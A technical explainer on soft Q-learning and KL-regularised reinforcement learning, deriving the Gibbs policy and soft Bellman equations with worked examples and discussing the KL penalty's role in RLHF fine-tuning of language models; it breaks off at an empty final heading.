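# Soft Q-learning and soft value functions: entropy-regularised reward and its use in alignment

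## Rewards, values and the penalty for straying from a reference policy

In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a default way of behaving that the designer supplies. The penalty also changes the agent's estimates of future reward, which are called "soft" values because a smooth average replaces the maximum over actions used in the standard theory. Soft Q-learning is the family of algorithms that learn these values from experience.

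The subject developed in control theory and robotics. Since 2019, the same objective has become a common way to fine-tune language models on human judgements. A single number, the temperature, sets how far the model may move from its starting point to increase reward. This use connects the subject to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and the penalty limits how strongly training can optimise it.

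### Decision processes and ordinary values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities for moving to each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

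Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, interpret discounting by γ as equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the agent enters a dead state and receives no further reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 at its goal, loses 0.01 in a hazard cell and has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, so γ is 0.9. If the direct route takes 5 moves and crosses one hazard cell, while a safe detour takes 11 moves, the direct route is worth about 0.58 and the detour about 0.31.

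These figures are values. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the same expectation when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best possible policy the two obey the Bellman optimality equation (the subscript marks them off from the soft values, plain V and Q):

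V_hard(s) = max over a of Q_hard(s, a), where Q_hard(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_hard(s′)]

The equation breaks a long problem into single steps. Given the value of every possible next state, an agent only needs to compare its immediate options, and the best one determines the value of the current state.

The maximum is hard in the sense that the size of the gap between Q-values doesn't affect which action is chosen. If one action has a Q-value of 1.00 and another 1.01, the greedy policy takes the second every time. In a fully observed MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the ordinary objective gives an agent no reason to spread probability over several actions.

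### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A choice between two actions at 50% each has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats. At 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, and it is zero when one action is certain.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. It is the average, under the first of them, of the log-ratio of their probabilities:

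KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

If a policy π assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two actions, and the reference policy π_ref assigns 50% to each, the KL divergence of π from π_ref is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.368 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, and swapping π and π_ref in this example gives about 0.511 nats.

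The divergence is largest when a policy favours actions that are rare under the reference. An agent that always takes an action to which the reference gives probability p has a divergence of log(1/p) nats, which is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 6.9 when p is 1/1000. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any policy that ever takes it.

### The regularised objective

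Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, state the objective in its general form. The agent maximises expected discounted reward, minus β times the divergence from the reference policy at every step:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( r(s_t, a_t) − β KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t)) ) ]

The weight β is the temperature. As β approaches zero, the problem reduces to ordinary reward maximisation, and as β grows, the best policy approaches the reference. For values in between, the best policy is the reference reweighted towards high-value actions, called the Gibbs policy. The best policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reported value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward.

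Because the sum runs over the whole future, the agent also steers towards states where it will have room to vary its actions later. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with Boltzmann exploration, an older method that randomises at the current step without steering towards such states. Without discounting, the per-step penalties add up to a single KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's distributions over whole trajectories. Blumenthal and colleagues show that this happens because the policy and the reference face the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio of trajectory probabilities.

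Much of the literature uses a different-looking objective, which adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward and mentions no reference policy. This "maximum-entropy" version is the special case of a uniform reference. If π_ref gives each of |A| actions the probability 1/|A|, then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log [π(a) |A|] = log|A| − H(π)

The numbers above are consistent with this, since 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Subtracting β KL is thus the same as adding β H(π) and subtracting the constant β log|A| at each step. Over an infinite discounted run, these constants sum to β log|A| / (1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which policy is best.

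The choice between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty can change the agent's behaviour if the agent's own actions decide when the episode ends and no rewards or penalties are counted after that. With discrete actions, an entropy bonus is never negative, so the agent has a reason to prolong the episode, whereas a KL penalty never adds reward for an extra step.

### Where the idea came from, and what people wanted from it

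The penalty first attracted interest because it makes hard problems easier to solve. Kappen's 2005 paper *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* studied how to steer systems subject to random noise. The general equation for the best control is non-linear and very hard to solve in many dimensions. Kappen restricted the problem so that control enters the motion linearly, effort is penalised by the square of its size, and the penalty is light only in directions where there is noise. A logarithmic change of variable then makes the equation linear, and one can solve it by simulating the uncontrolled system and averaging over its paths.

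In this theory, the noise acts as a temperature. In Kappen's example, a spider walking home should cross the lake by the short, narrow bridge if it is sober, but walk around the lake if it is drunk, because one random sway could tip it off the bridge into the water. Blumenthal and colleagues show that, with Brownian noise, the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled paths reduces to exactly the squared-effort cost.

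A year later Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, built the KL divergence directly into the control problem. Todorov's controller chooses the probabilities of the next state and is penalised by their divergence from the system's uncontrolled probabilities. The substitution z = exp(−v), where v is the optimal cost from a state, makes the Bellman equation linear. Todorov's learning algorithm based on this equation matched Q-learning, the standard method, on a small grid world and converged clearly faster on a larger one. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov connected this class of problems to Kappen's in 2012. Todorov's penalty applies to transition probabilities, whereas the modern one applies to action probabilities. The two are equivalent when each action leads with certainty to its own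 distinct next state, as in text generation.

Other work modelled people, who do not choose perfectly. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) infers what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. If it assumed that drivers always choose optimally, a single odd turn would rule out every plausible reward. It assumes instead that a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so equally good routes are equally likely and bad ones are rare.

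Their comparison with a rival model shows why future randomness matters. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. If a model scores each action by the best reward that can follow, the two first roads tie, so the unshared route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, because it scores the shared road higher for leading to two good options.

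The team tested the models on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 7,403 trips in the test set. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the rival model and 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule. The gain over the rival model is statistically significant but small. The maximum-entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher average log probability than the rival model did (−6.85 against −7.91), which is better evidence for the approach.

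Reweighting whole paths in this way works when actions have deterministic outcomes. It fails when outcomes are random, because a path that includes a winning lottery ticket would gain probability for its high reward even though the agent can't make the ticket win. The 2008 model avoided this problem by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Two years later, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* replaced that assumption with a principle that conditions each choice only on the information revealed so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the resulting model of a human demonstrator as someone who maximises return plus an entropy bonus, which is the regularised objective with a uniform reference policy.

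People who build agents were interested in entropy regularisation for exploration and robustness. After one encounter with the hazard cell, and before it has found the goal, the warehouse robot estimates the direct route at slightly below zero and everything else at zero. A greedy robot will then avoid the direct route, even though it is the best one. An entropy bonus keeps some probability on that route, and keeps more when the estimated loss is smaller. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that learning many ways of doing a task also makes an agent more robust, because it has more alternatives when something disturbs it, and that such a policy is a better starting point for learning a narrower skill.

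These practical benefits do not show that an agent ought to be random. When a system is known only through a set of measured averages, the maximum-entropy distribution is the most likely one, by a theorem of probability. Blumenthal and colleagues point out that no such theorem covers the pursuit of reward, where maximum entropy is an assumption. The temperature and the reference policy are therefore design choices that have to be judged by their results.

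In 2016 Fox and colleagues introduced G-learning to deal with noise in Q-value estimates. Early in learning, Q-values are mostly error, and a hard maximum picks whichever error is largest. G-learning penalises departures from a prior policy and relaxes the penalty as the estimates improve. In 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues extended soft Q-learning to neural networks and continuous actions, and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. The same year, Schulman and colleagues showed that soft Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, make equivalent updates under suitable conditions.

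Also in 2017, Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to generated sequences. They trained a recurrent neural network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. These rules capture only a little of what makes a tune good, so a network trained on them alone could satisfy every rule and forget what it had learned from real music. To preserve that learning, they added a penalty for KL divergence from the original network. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same penalty to the language model GPT-2, with a reward learned from human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to keep the text coherent and, more importantly for alignment, to keep the model from producing outputs where the learned reward was no longer valid.

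### Language models as policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the pattern of that 2019 work. It starts from a model that has learned to predict text, usually after further training on examples of good answers. People see pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref, the language model as it stood before this stage. Training optimises the reward model's score as a proxy reward, but the designers want good answers. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

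Writing a response can be modelled as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Transitions are deterministic because choosing a token appends it to the text. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. Usually, the reward is zero until the episode ends, when the reward model scores the complete response, and γ is 1, so the reward for a long response is not discounted. A language model is already a policy in this token-level MDP because it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

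Because transitions are deterministic, the Bellman equation's average over next states reduces to a single term. Determinism also makes the penalty easy to estimate from a sampled response. For each token, one takes the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference's, then adds up these logs. If the trained model made each token of a 100-token answer twice as likely as the reference did, the sum is 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is roughly 3.5 points of reward.

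The choice of reference policy matters far more for language models than in robotics. An entropy bonus pulls the model towards a uniform policy, which produces gibberish when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Using the pre-trained model as the reference pulls it towards fluent text instead. The penalty for departing from this reference is large where only one continuation is grammatical, because the reference puts nearly all its probability there, and small where the model shifts probability among many acceptable continuations.

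## The one-step problem and its exact solution

The regularised objective has an exact solution, which is easiest to derive for a single decision. Suppose an agent picks one action a, receives a known reward r(a) and stops. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Problems with many steps have the same solution at each state, with the value of the future added to the reward.

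### Deriving the best policy

Schulman and colleagues solve the problem without calculus, by writing down a candidate and showing that no policy can beat it. The candidate multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r(a)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

This is the Gibbs policy. Its normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, E_ref[exp(r/β)].

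Now take any policy π and work out its divergence from π*. Since log π*(a) = log π_ref(a) + r(a)/β − log Z,

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The left-hand side is the objective. On the right, the first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and the first term is the highest score any policy can reach. Every other policy scores exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) lower, so maximising regularised reward is the same problem as matching a fixed target distribution.

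Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising under a constraint (here, that probabilities sum to one). The derivation shows that, at the optimum, r(a) − β log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] is the same for every action. If it were higher for one action than for another, the agent could improve the objective by shifting a little probability from the second to the first.

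### The soft value

The best achievable score is the soft value of the problem:

V = β log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

Physicists call the logarithm of Z the log-partition function. It behaves like a softened maximum because the exponential gives high rewards disproportionate weight in the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward.

V can't exceed the largest reward, since the average of exp(r/β) can't exceed its largest value. It can't fall below the reference's mean reward, because the agent can follow the reference and incur no penalty. A second lower bound comes from always taking the best action, which yields the maximum reward minus β log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of that action. V is therefore at most β log(1/p) below the maximum, and the gap can be wide only if the reference rarely takes the best action or β is large.

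Consider a question with three possible answers, at β = 1. The reference usually gives the weak answer and seldom the good one.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Gibbs probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| Fair | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| Good | 0.10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products sum to Z = 2.154, so V = log 2.154, or about 0.77. This lies between the reference's mean reward of 0.5 and the maximum of 2. The Gibbs policy has a mean reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, and the difference is again about 0.77.

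The fair answer ends up the most likely, even though the good one has twice the reward, because the fair answer was three times as likely under the reference. Always giving the good answer would bring a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, for a net score of −0.30, which at this temperature is worse than leaving the reference unchanged.

### What the solution depends on

For any two actions a and b, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

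π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Rewards affect the odds between two answers only through their difference. In the example, the odds of the good answer against the weak one rise from 1:6 to about 1.23:1, a factor of e², or 7.39. Adding 10 to all three rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged and raise V by 10.

When rewards are learned from human comparisons, the usual statistical model is that the chance that people prefer one response depends on the gap between the two rewards. Zhao shows that under this model, adding a constant to all the rewards for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the data can't determine the constant. The constant changes V but not the Gibbs policy, so comparing the soft values of two different prompts under such a reward model may be meaningless.

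Reward and β affect the policy only through their ratio, so rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 2 give the same probabilities as in the table, but V doubles.

The reference probability enters as a multiplier, so an action that the reference never takes has zero probability under the Gibbs policy, however large its reward. If the reference gives every action some probability, so does the Gibbs policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a formal guarantee against collapse onto a few outputs, but the guarantee is weak in practice because a non-zero probability can still be negligible. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of one point changes the odds between two actions by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

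### A whole response as one action

To apply the result to a language model, treat the complete response y to a prompt x as a single action:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is the target distribution of RLHF. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that it depends on the objective and not on the training algorithm. Two teams that use different algorithms with the same reward, reference and β have the same target, although their trained models may deviate from it in different ways.

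Computing π* by enumeration is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Training therefore only approximates π*, and a given network may have no weights that reproduce it exactly.

The zero-probability rule rarely excludes a response outright in language models. As Zhao notes, they usually give every token some probability, but the probability of a particular long response can be astronomically small. Such a response can still become common after training. If the reference makes one response a billion times less likely than another, a reward advantage of β × log 10⁹ makes them equally likely in the optimal policy. At β = 0.05, that advantage is only 1.04 points. Whether the change is helpful or harmful depends on whether the reward was right about that response, which is covered in the later discussion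 of reward errors.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then normalises. Here π_ref is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the Gibbs policy is the posterior. On this view, fine-tuning updates a model of plausible text on the information that the text should also score well.

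We can sample from the Gibbs policy by filtering draws from the reference. In the three-answer example, suppose we draw an answer from the reference and keep it with probability exp(r − 2), which is 1 for the good answer, 0.37 for the fair one and 0.14 for the weak one. About 29% of draws are kept, and the kept answers occur in exactly the Gibbs proportions. The Gibbs policy is therefore the reference conditioned on passing a random test that high-reward answers pass more often. Subtracting the maximum reward, here 2, keeps the probabilities from exceeding 1 and leaves the policy unchanged, because only differences in reward matter. Such a test can therefore be constructed whenever the rewards have an upper limit.

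If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the Gibbs policy multiplies the text's reference probability by that probability raised to the power 1/β, where β is the temperature, and then renormalises. At β = 1, the result is exactly the reference conditioned on being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the probability is squared, as if each text had passed two independent tests, and at β = 0.05 it is as if each had passed twenty. If one text is nine times as likely as another to be inoffensive, its odds relative to the other improve ninefold at β = 1 and by a factor of about 10¹⁹ at β = 0.05.

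The formula has the Bayesian form at every temperature, but at low temperatures it describes someone who counts the same evidence repeatedly. A learned reward also need not be the log-probability of anything one would want to condition on. The equivalence is mathematically exact, but whether a particular training run amounts to sensible inference depends on its reward and its β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account currently gives little guidance on choosing these settings.

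The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. RL with a KL penalty approximates the target by variational inference, searching among the distributions a network can represent for the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Another way is to sample from the reference and discard bad outputs. The target needn't come from exponentiating a reward. For a dialogue system that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest a target that gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

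### What happens without the penalty

Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to criticise ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or spreads it among several if they tie. They argue that this collapse is a flaw in the objective. Better exploration wouldn't fix it, since the optimum would be the same, and neither would a perfect reward. Even if one response were the best, they write, nobody would want a language model that produced only that response.

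This is correct about the optimum, but it is less clear whether it explains the degeneration that people see in practice. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) rewarded a language model with 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Countless different texts earned the full reward and any mixture of them was optimal, yet the model converged on a narrow set that mentioned Paris again and again.

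Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer an explanation that fits such cases. They show that with rewards of 0 and 1, an ideal training step moves probability from wrong responses to right ones and leaves the proportions among the right ones unchanged. Real steps use a limited number of samples, so they are noisy. They prove that when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, this noise alone makes entropy fall on average under certain conditions, even if the average update is zero. Part of the collapse may therefore come from the training process rather than from the optimum.

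The penalty doesn't guarantee diversity either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the regularised target itself tends to concentrate its mass under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers. By the odds formula, two answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference. If the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 9% and 1%, and both earn the same reward, their odds stay at 9:1 at every β.

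*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees with Korbak and colleagues that maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards collapse, but proposes a different remedy. It divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. A KL penalty can then serve only to keep the model near its starting point.

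### The dispute over what the penalty is for

When Korbak presented the argument on the Alignment Forum, several commenters accepted the mathematics but disputed its significance. One objection was that the best action usually isn't random. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze has no use for probability spread over the ten shortest paths. If people want ten different answers to a question, the objection went, the designer should reward variety directly instead of keeping the model close to the distribution of web text. For example, each answer could be scored on whether it helps given that the previous ones failed.

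The commenter who pressed this point thought the penalty was useful mainly for other reasons. It keeps the model exploring, as an entropy bonus does for the warehouse robot, and it slows the model's drift so that the reward model can keep up. On this view, closeness to the reference is a means to better training, and a designer with an excellent reward would want less and less of it.

The paper addresses part of the objection in a footnote, which concedes that people may care only about the single best output in translation or summarisation. But a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and the model's most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples. These are good reasons to keep a distribution, but not to keep the reference's distribution in particular.

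Korbak's reply in the discussion addresses that better. He says a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, but the prior can make up for some of the model's flaws. Web text already reflects a good deal of human knowledge and values, and a reward model that only has to adjust this distribution needn't be reliable on arbitrary text. He adds that a Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward model blindly. I think this is the strongest argument for the penalty, but it is very different from the original claim that collapse would be bad even with a perfect reward, and quite close to the objector's second reason. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether rewards will ever be good enough to make a prior unnecessary. Another commenter expected that they wouldn't be for tasks as complex as telling the truth, and so regarded closeness to existing data as an important safeguard.

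Another objection was that the explicit penalty may be unnecessary. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, already limits how far the policy moves in each update, and one commenter reported that the KL term can be dropped from the reward with suitable tuning. Korbak answered that such limits are implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior. That holds if training stops early. But limiting each update slows the policy without changing the optimum, so a long enough run can still end at the collapsed optimum.

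The derivation of π* assumes that the rewards are known, so it doesn't show how an agent should explore to learn them. In 2020, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* showed that the popular approximation of treating reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even in very basic problems where the agent has to consider what it will learn from its actions. Randomness inherited from the reference lets the agent try alternatives, but doesn't direct it towards the ones worth trying.

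Korbak's largest concession concerned language models that act, for example by querying a search engine or working through a task in several steps. People may want such a model to pick the best action in each situation, in which case closeness to the original distribution might have only instrumental value. He thought closeness could have value in itself for a model meant to serve as a store of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

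In either case, the quality of the prior depends on the model that supplies it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which combines theory with experiments on planning tasks, finds that when the base model is capable, a KL penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation but somewhat reduces training accuracy. When the base model is weak, the same penalty can hold back learning by keeping the policy close to a poor starting point.

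## Soft value functions and the soft Bellman equations

The Gibbs policy is the exact solution for a single decision with a known reward. In a longer problem, an action also determines which decisions come later, and those decisions have their own rewards and penalties. Soft value functions summarise these later rewards and penalties in one number for each state or action.

A tree with two decisions shows how this works. At the root, the reference policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. B gives no immediate reward and leads to a second choice between C, with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and D, with reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. Let β be 0.1 and γ be 1. The best outcome requires two choices that the reference policy rarely makes, so the policy reaches it in only 1% of episodes.

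### The value of a fixed policy

Schulman and colleagues define the soft value of a state under a policy π as the expected discounted sum of rewards minus penalties, starting from that state:

V_π(s) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ (r_t − β KL_t) | s_0 = s ]

Here KL_t is the divergence of π from π_ref in the state that the agent occupies at step t. The soft Q-value fixes the first action as well, and its penalties start one step later:

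Q_π(s, a) = E[ r_0 + Σ_{t≥1} γᵗ (r_t − β KL_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

Q leaves out the first penalty because KL_0 is an average over all the actions π might take in s, so it is the same whichever action the agent takes. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, use the same definition in their work on G-learning for a similar reason, that the first action is already known. The omission also lets the agent use Q to work out how likely an action ought to be, because Q then measures what follows the action regardless of how likely π was to choose it.

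To get V from Q, separate the first step from the rest of the sum. The first penalty comes out as −β KL(s), and what remains is the average of Q over the actions that π takes:

V_π(s) = E_{a∼π}[Q_π(s, a)] − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

In the other direction, Q is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_π(s′)]

The policy that always picks B and then D makes two choices, each with a reference probability of 0.1, so each incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.230. Its value at B is therefore 1 − 0.230 = 0.770. The Q-value of B at the root is also 0.770, because it includes the penalty for choosing D but not the one for choosing B. Subtracting the penalty for choosing B gives a root value of 0.539. The reference policy incurs no penalties, so its soft values are its expected rewards, 0.1 at B and 0.46 at the root.

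### The best policy, working backwards

The first equation has the same form as the one-step objective, with Q in place of the reward. If the agent knew the Q-values under optimal future behaviour, it could therefore apply the one-step solution directly. Dynamic programming finds those Q-values by working backwards from the last decision, which has no future to account for.

In the tree, the last decision is the one at B. The Q-values of C and D are just their rewards, so

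V(B) = 0.1 × log(0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e¹⁰) ≈ 0.770

The best policy at B picks D 99.96% of the time, which is why its value is so close to that of always picking D. At the root, the Q-value of A is 0.5 and that of B is now 0.770, which gives

V(root) = 0.1 × log(0.9 × e⁵ + 0.1 × e^7.70) ≈ 0.587

In this average, B contributes about 220 of the total of 354, so π*(B) ≈ 0.62. The agent raises the probability of B from 10% to 62% but still often picks A. Its mean reward is 0.811, and its total divergence from the reference is 2.24 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.224. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives 0.587 again. Committing fully to either option would be worse, since always picking A is worth 0.489, and B followed by D is worth 0.539.

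We can solve B first because the best behaviour there doesn't depend on the probability that the root gives to B. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the general derivation for the entropy version of the objective. Applying the one-step argument at each step gives the Gibbs policy and the value V(s), which is then used to compute the Q-values of the step before.

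With a reference policy, the result for every state and action is

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

The first two are the soft Bellman equations, which differ from the ordinary ones only in the maximum over actions. The average over next states is still an ordinary average, which matters when outcomes are random.

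The exponent in the policy contains the soft advantage, Q − V. An action is more likely under the policy than under the reference exactly when its Q-value exceeds the value of the state. At the root of the tree, the value is 0.587. B's Q-value is above this, so B gains probability, while A's is below it, so A loses some.

An agent can also reach the best policy by repeated improvement. Haarnoja and colleagues prove, for the entropy version, that if an agent computes the soft Q-values of its current policy and switches to the Gibbs policy for those values, no Q-value falls. In the tree, the first improvement on the reference lowers the probability of B from 10% to 0.2%, because the reference usually follows B with C, which makes B worth only 0.1. The same improvement also corrects the policy at B, so on the next round B is worth 0.770 and its probability rises to 62%. The root value rises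 from 0.46 to 0.491 and then to 0.587.

### One solution, and how fast an agent can find it

Some problems have no last decision. A robot may work indefinitely, or return to states it has already visited, so the values on the two sides of the equations depend on each other. The usual method is to guess all the Q-values, put the guess into the right-hand side, take the result as a better guess and repeat. Each round is a soft Bellman backup:

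(𝒯Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ β log Σ_{a′} π_ref(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β) ]

The method works because every backup shrinks the difference between any two guesses. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most ε at every state and action, so Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + ε. The log-average never falls when a Q-value rises, and adding ε to every Q-value raises it by exactly ε, because every exponential is multiplied by the same factor, exp(ε/β). Therefore V₁(s) ≤ V₂(s) + ε. Exchanging Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two soft values differ by at most ε in every state. Averaging over next states can't enlarge this difference, the discount multiplies it by γ, and the rewards cancel, so after one backup the two guesses differ by at most γε.

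Such a map is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting guess. After k backups, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial size (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). At γ = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of 100 within 44 backups, and at γ = 0.99 within 459. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same guarantee, so replacing the maximum does not slow worst-case convergence.

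No policy can achieve higher values than the fixed point. For any policy π, the average of its Q-values minus the penalty is at most the log-average of the same Q-values, because the log-average is the highest score in the one-step problem. One soft backup of Q_π therefore gives values at least as high as Q_π everywhere. Further backups never lower these values, which converge to the fixed point. The Gibbs policy for the fixed point attains the fixed-point values because the one-step bound holds with equality for that policy.

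The factor-of-100 calculation doesn't apply at γ = 1, where the proof shows only that differences don't grow. Text generation normally uses γ = 1. Haarnoja and colleagues discount future terms to keep the sum of rewards and entropies finite over an unlimited future, but a response has a limited length, so text generation doesn't need the discount. Each token also makes the text longer, so generation never returns to an earlier state. If the limit is T tokens, one can set the value after the final token to zero and work backwards. The first backup gives the exact Q-values for the last token, the second gives those for the token before it, and after T backups every value is exact.

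*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) analyses problems with a fixed number of steps, using the same regularised Bellman equations as soft Q-learning. This setting also suits text better than discounting does. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-token answer would count for less than 1% of its size at the start, which would favour short answers whenever the reward is positive.

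Exact backups remain impossible for a real language model because there are too many possible texts, so practical methods update the values from samples.

### How far soft values fall below hard ones

Penalties only subtract from the reward, so the soft value of a state can't exceed its ordinary optimal value, V_hard(s). To find out how far below it can be, consider an agent that follows an ordinary optimal policy and accepts the penalties. Such a policy can be deterministic, and its penalty at each step is then β times log(1/π_ref(a|s)) for the action it takes. The best regularised policy does at least as well as this one, so

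V_hard(s) − β E[ Σ_t γᵗ log(1/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) ] ≤ V(s) ≤ V_hard(s)

where the expectation follows the ordinary optimal policy. If the reference gives each of that policy's actions a probability of at least p, the gap is at most β log(1/p)/(1 − γ) in an endless discounted problem, and at most Tβ log(1/p) in an undiscounted problem with T steps. In the tree, T is 2 and p is 0.1, so the bound is 0.461. The actual gap is 1 − 0.587, or 0.413.

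The bound grows with the number of steps, so a temperature that hardly affects a single decision can have a dominant effect over a long sequence. At β = 0.05, an action with a reference probability of 0.3 adds about 0.06 to the bound. An answer of 200 such tokens adds about 12, which may exceed the range of a reward model's scores.

Accepting the gap can make learning easier. Tiapkin and colleagues show that an agent can come within ε of the best regularised policy after a number of episodes that grows as 1/(εβ), ignoring factors that depend on the problem's size. The best possible rate for the ordinary objective is 1/ε². They describe this as trading bias for fewer samples. The advantage applies when the goal is the regularised policy. Reaching the ordinary optimum requires lowering β along with ε to close the gap, and if β is proportional to ε, the rate returns to 1/ε².

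### Averaging over whole paths

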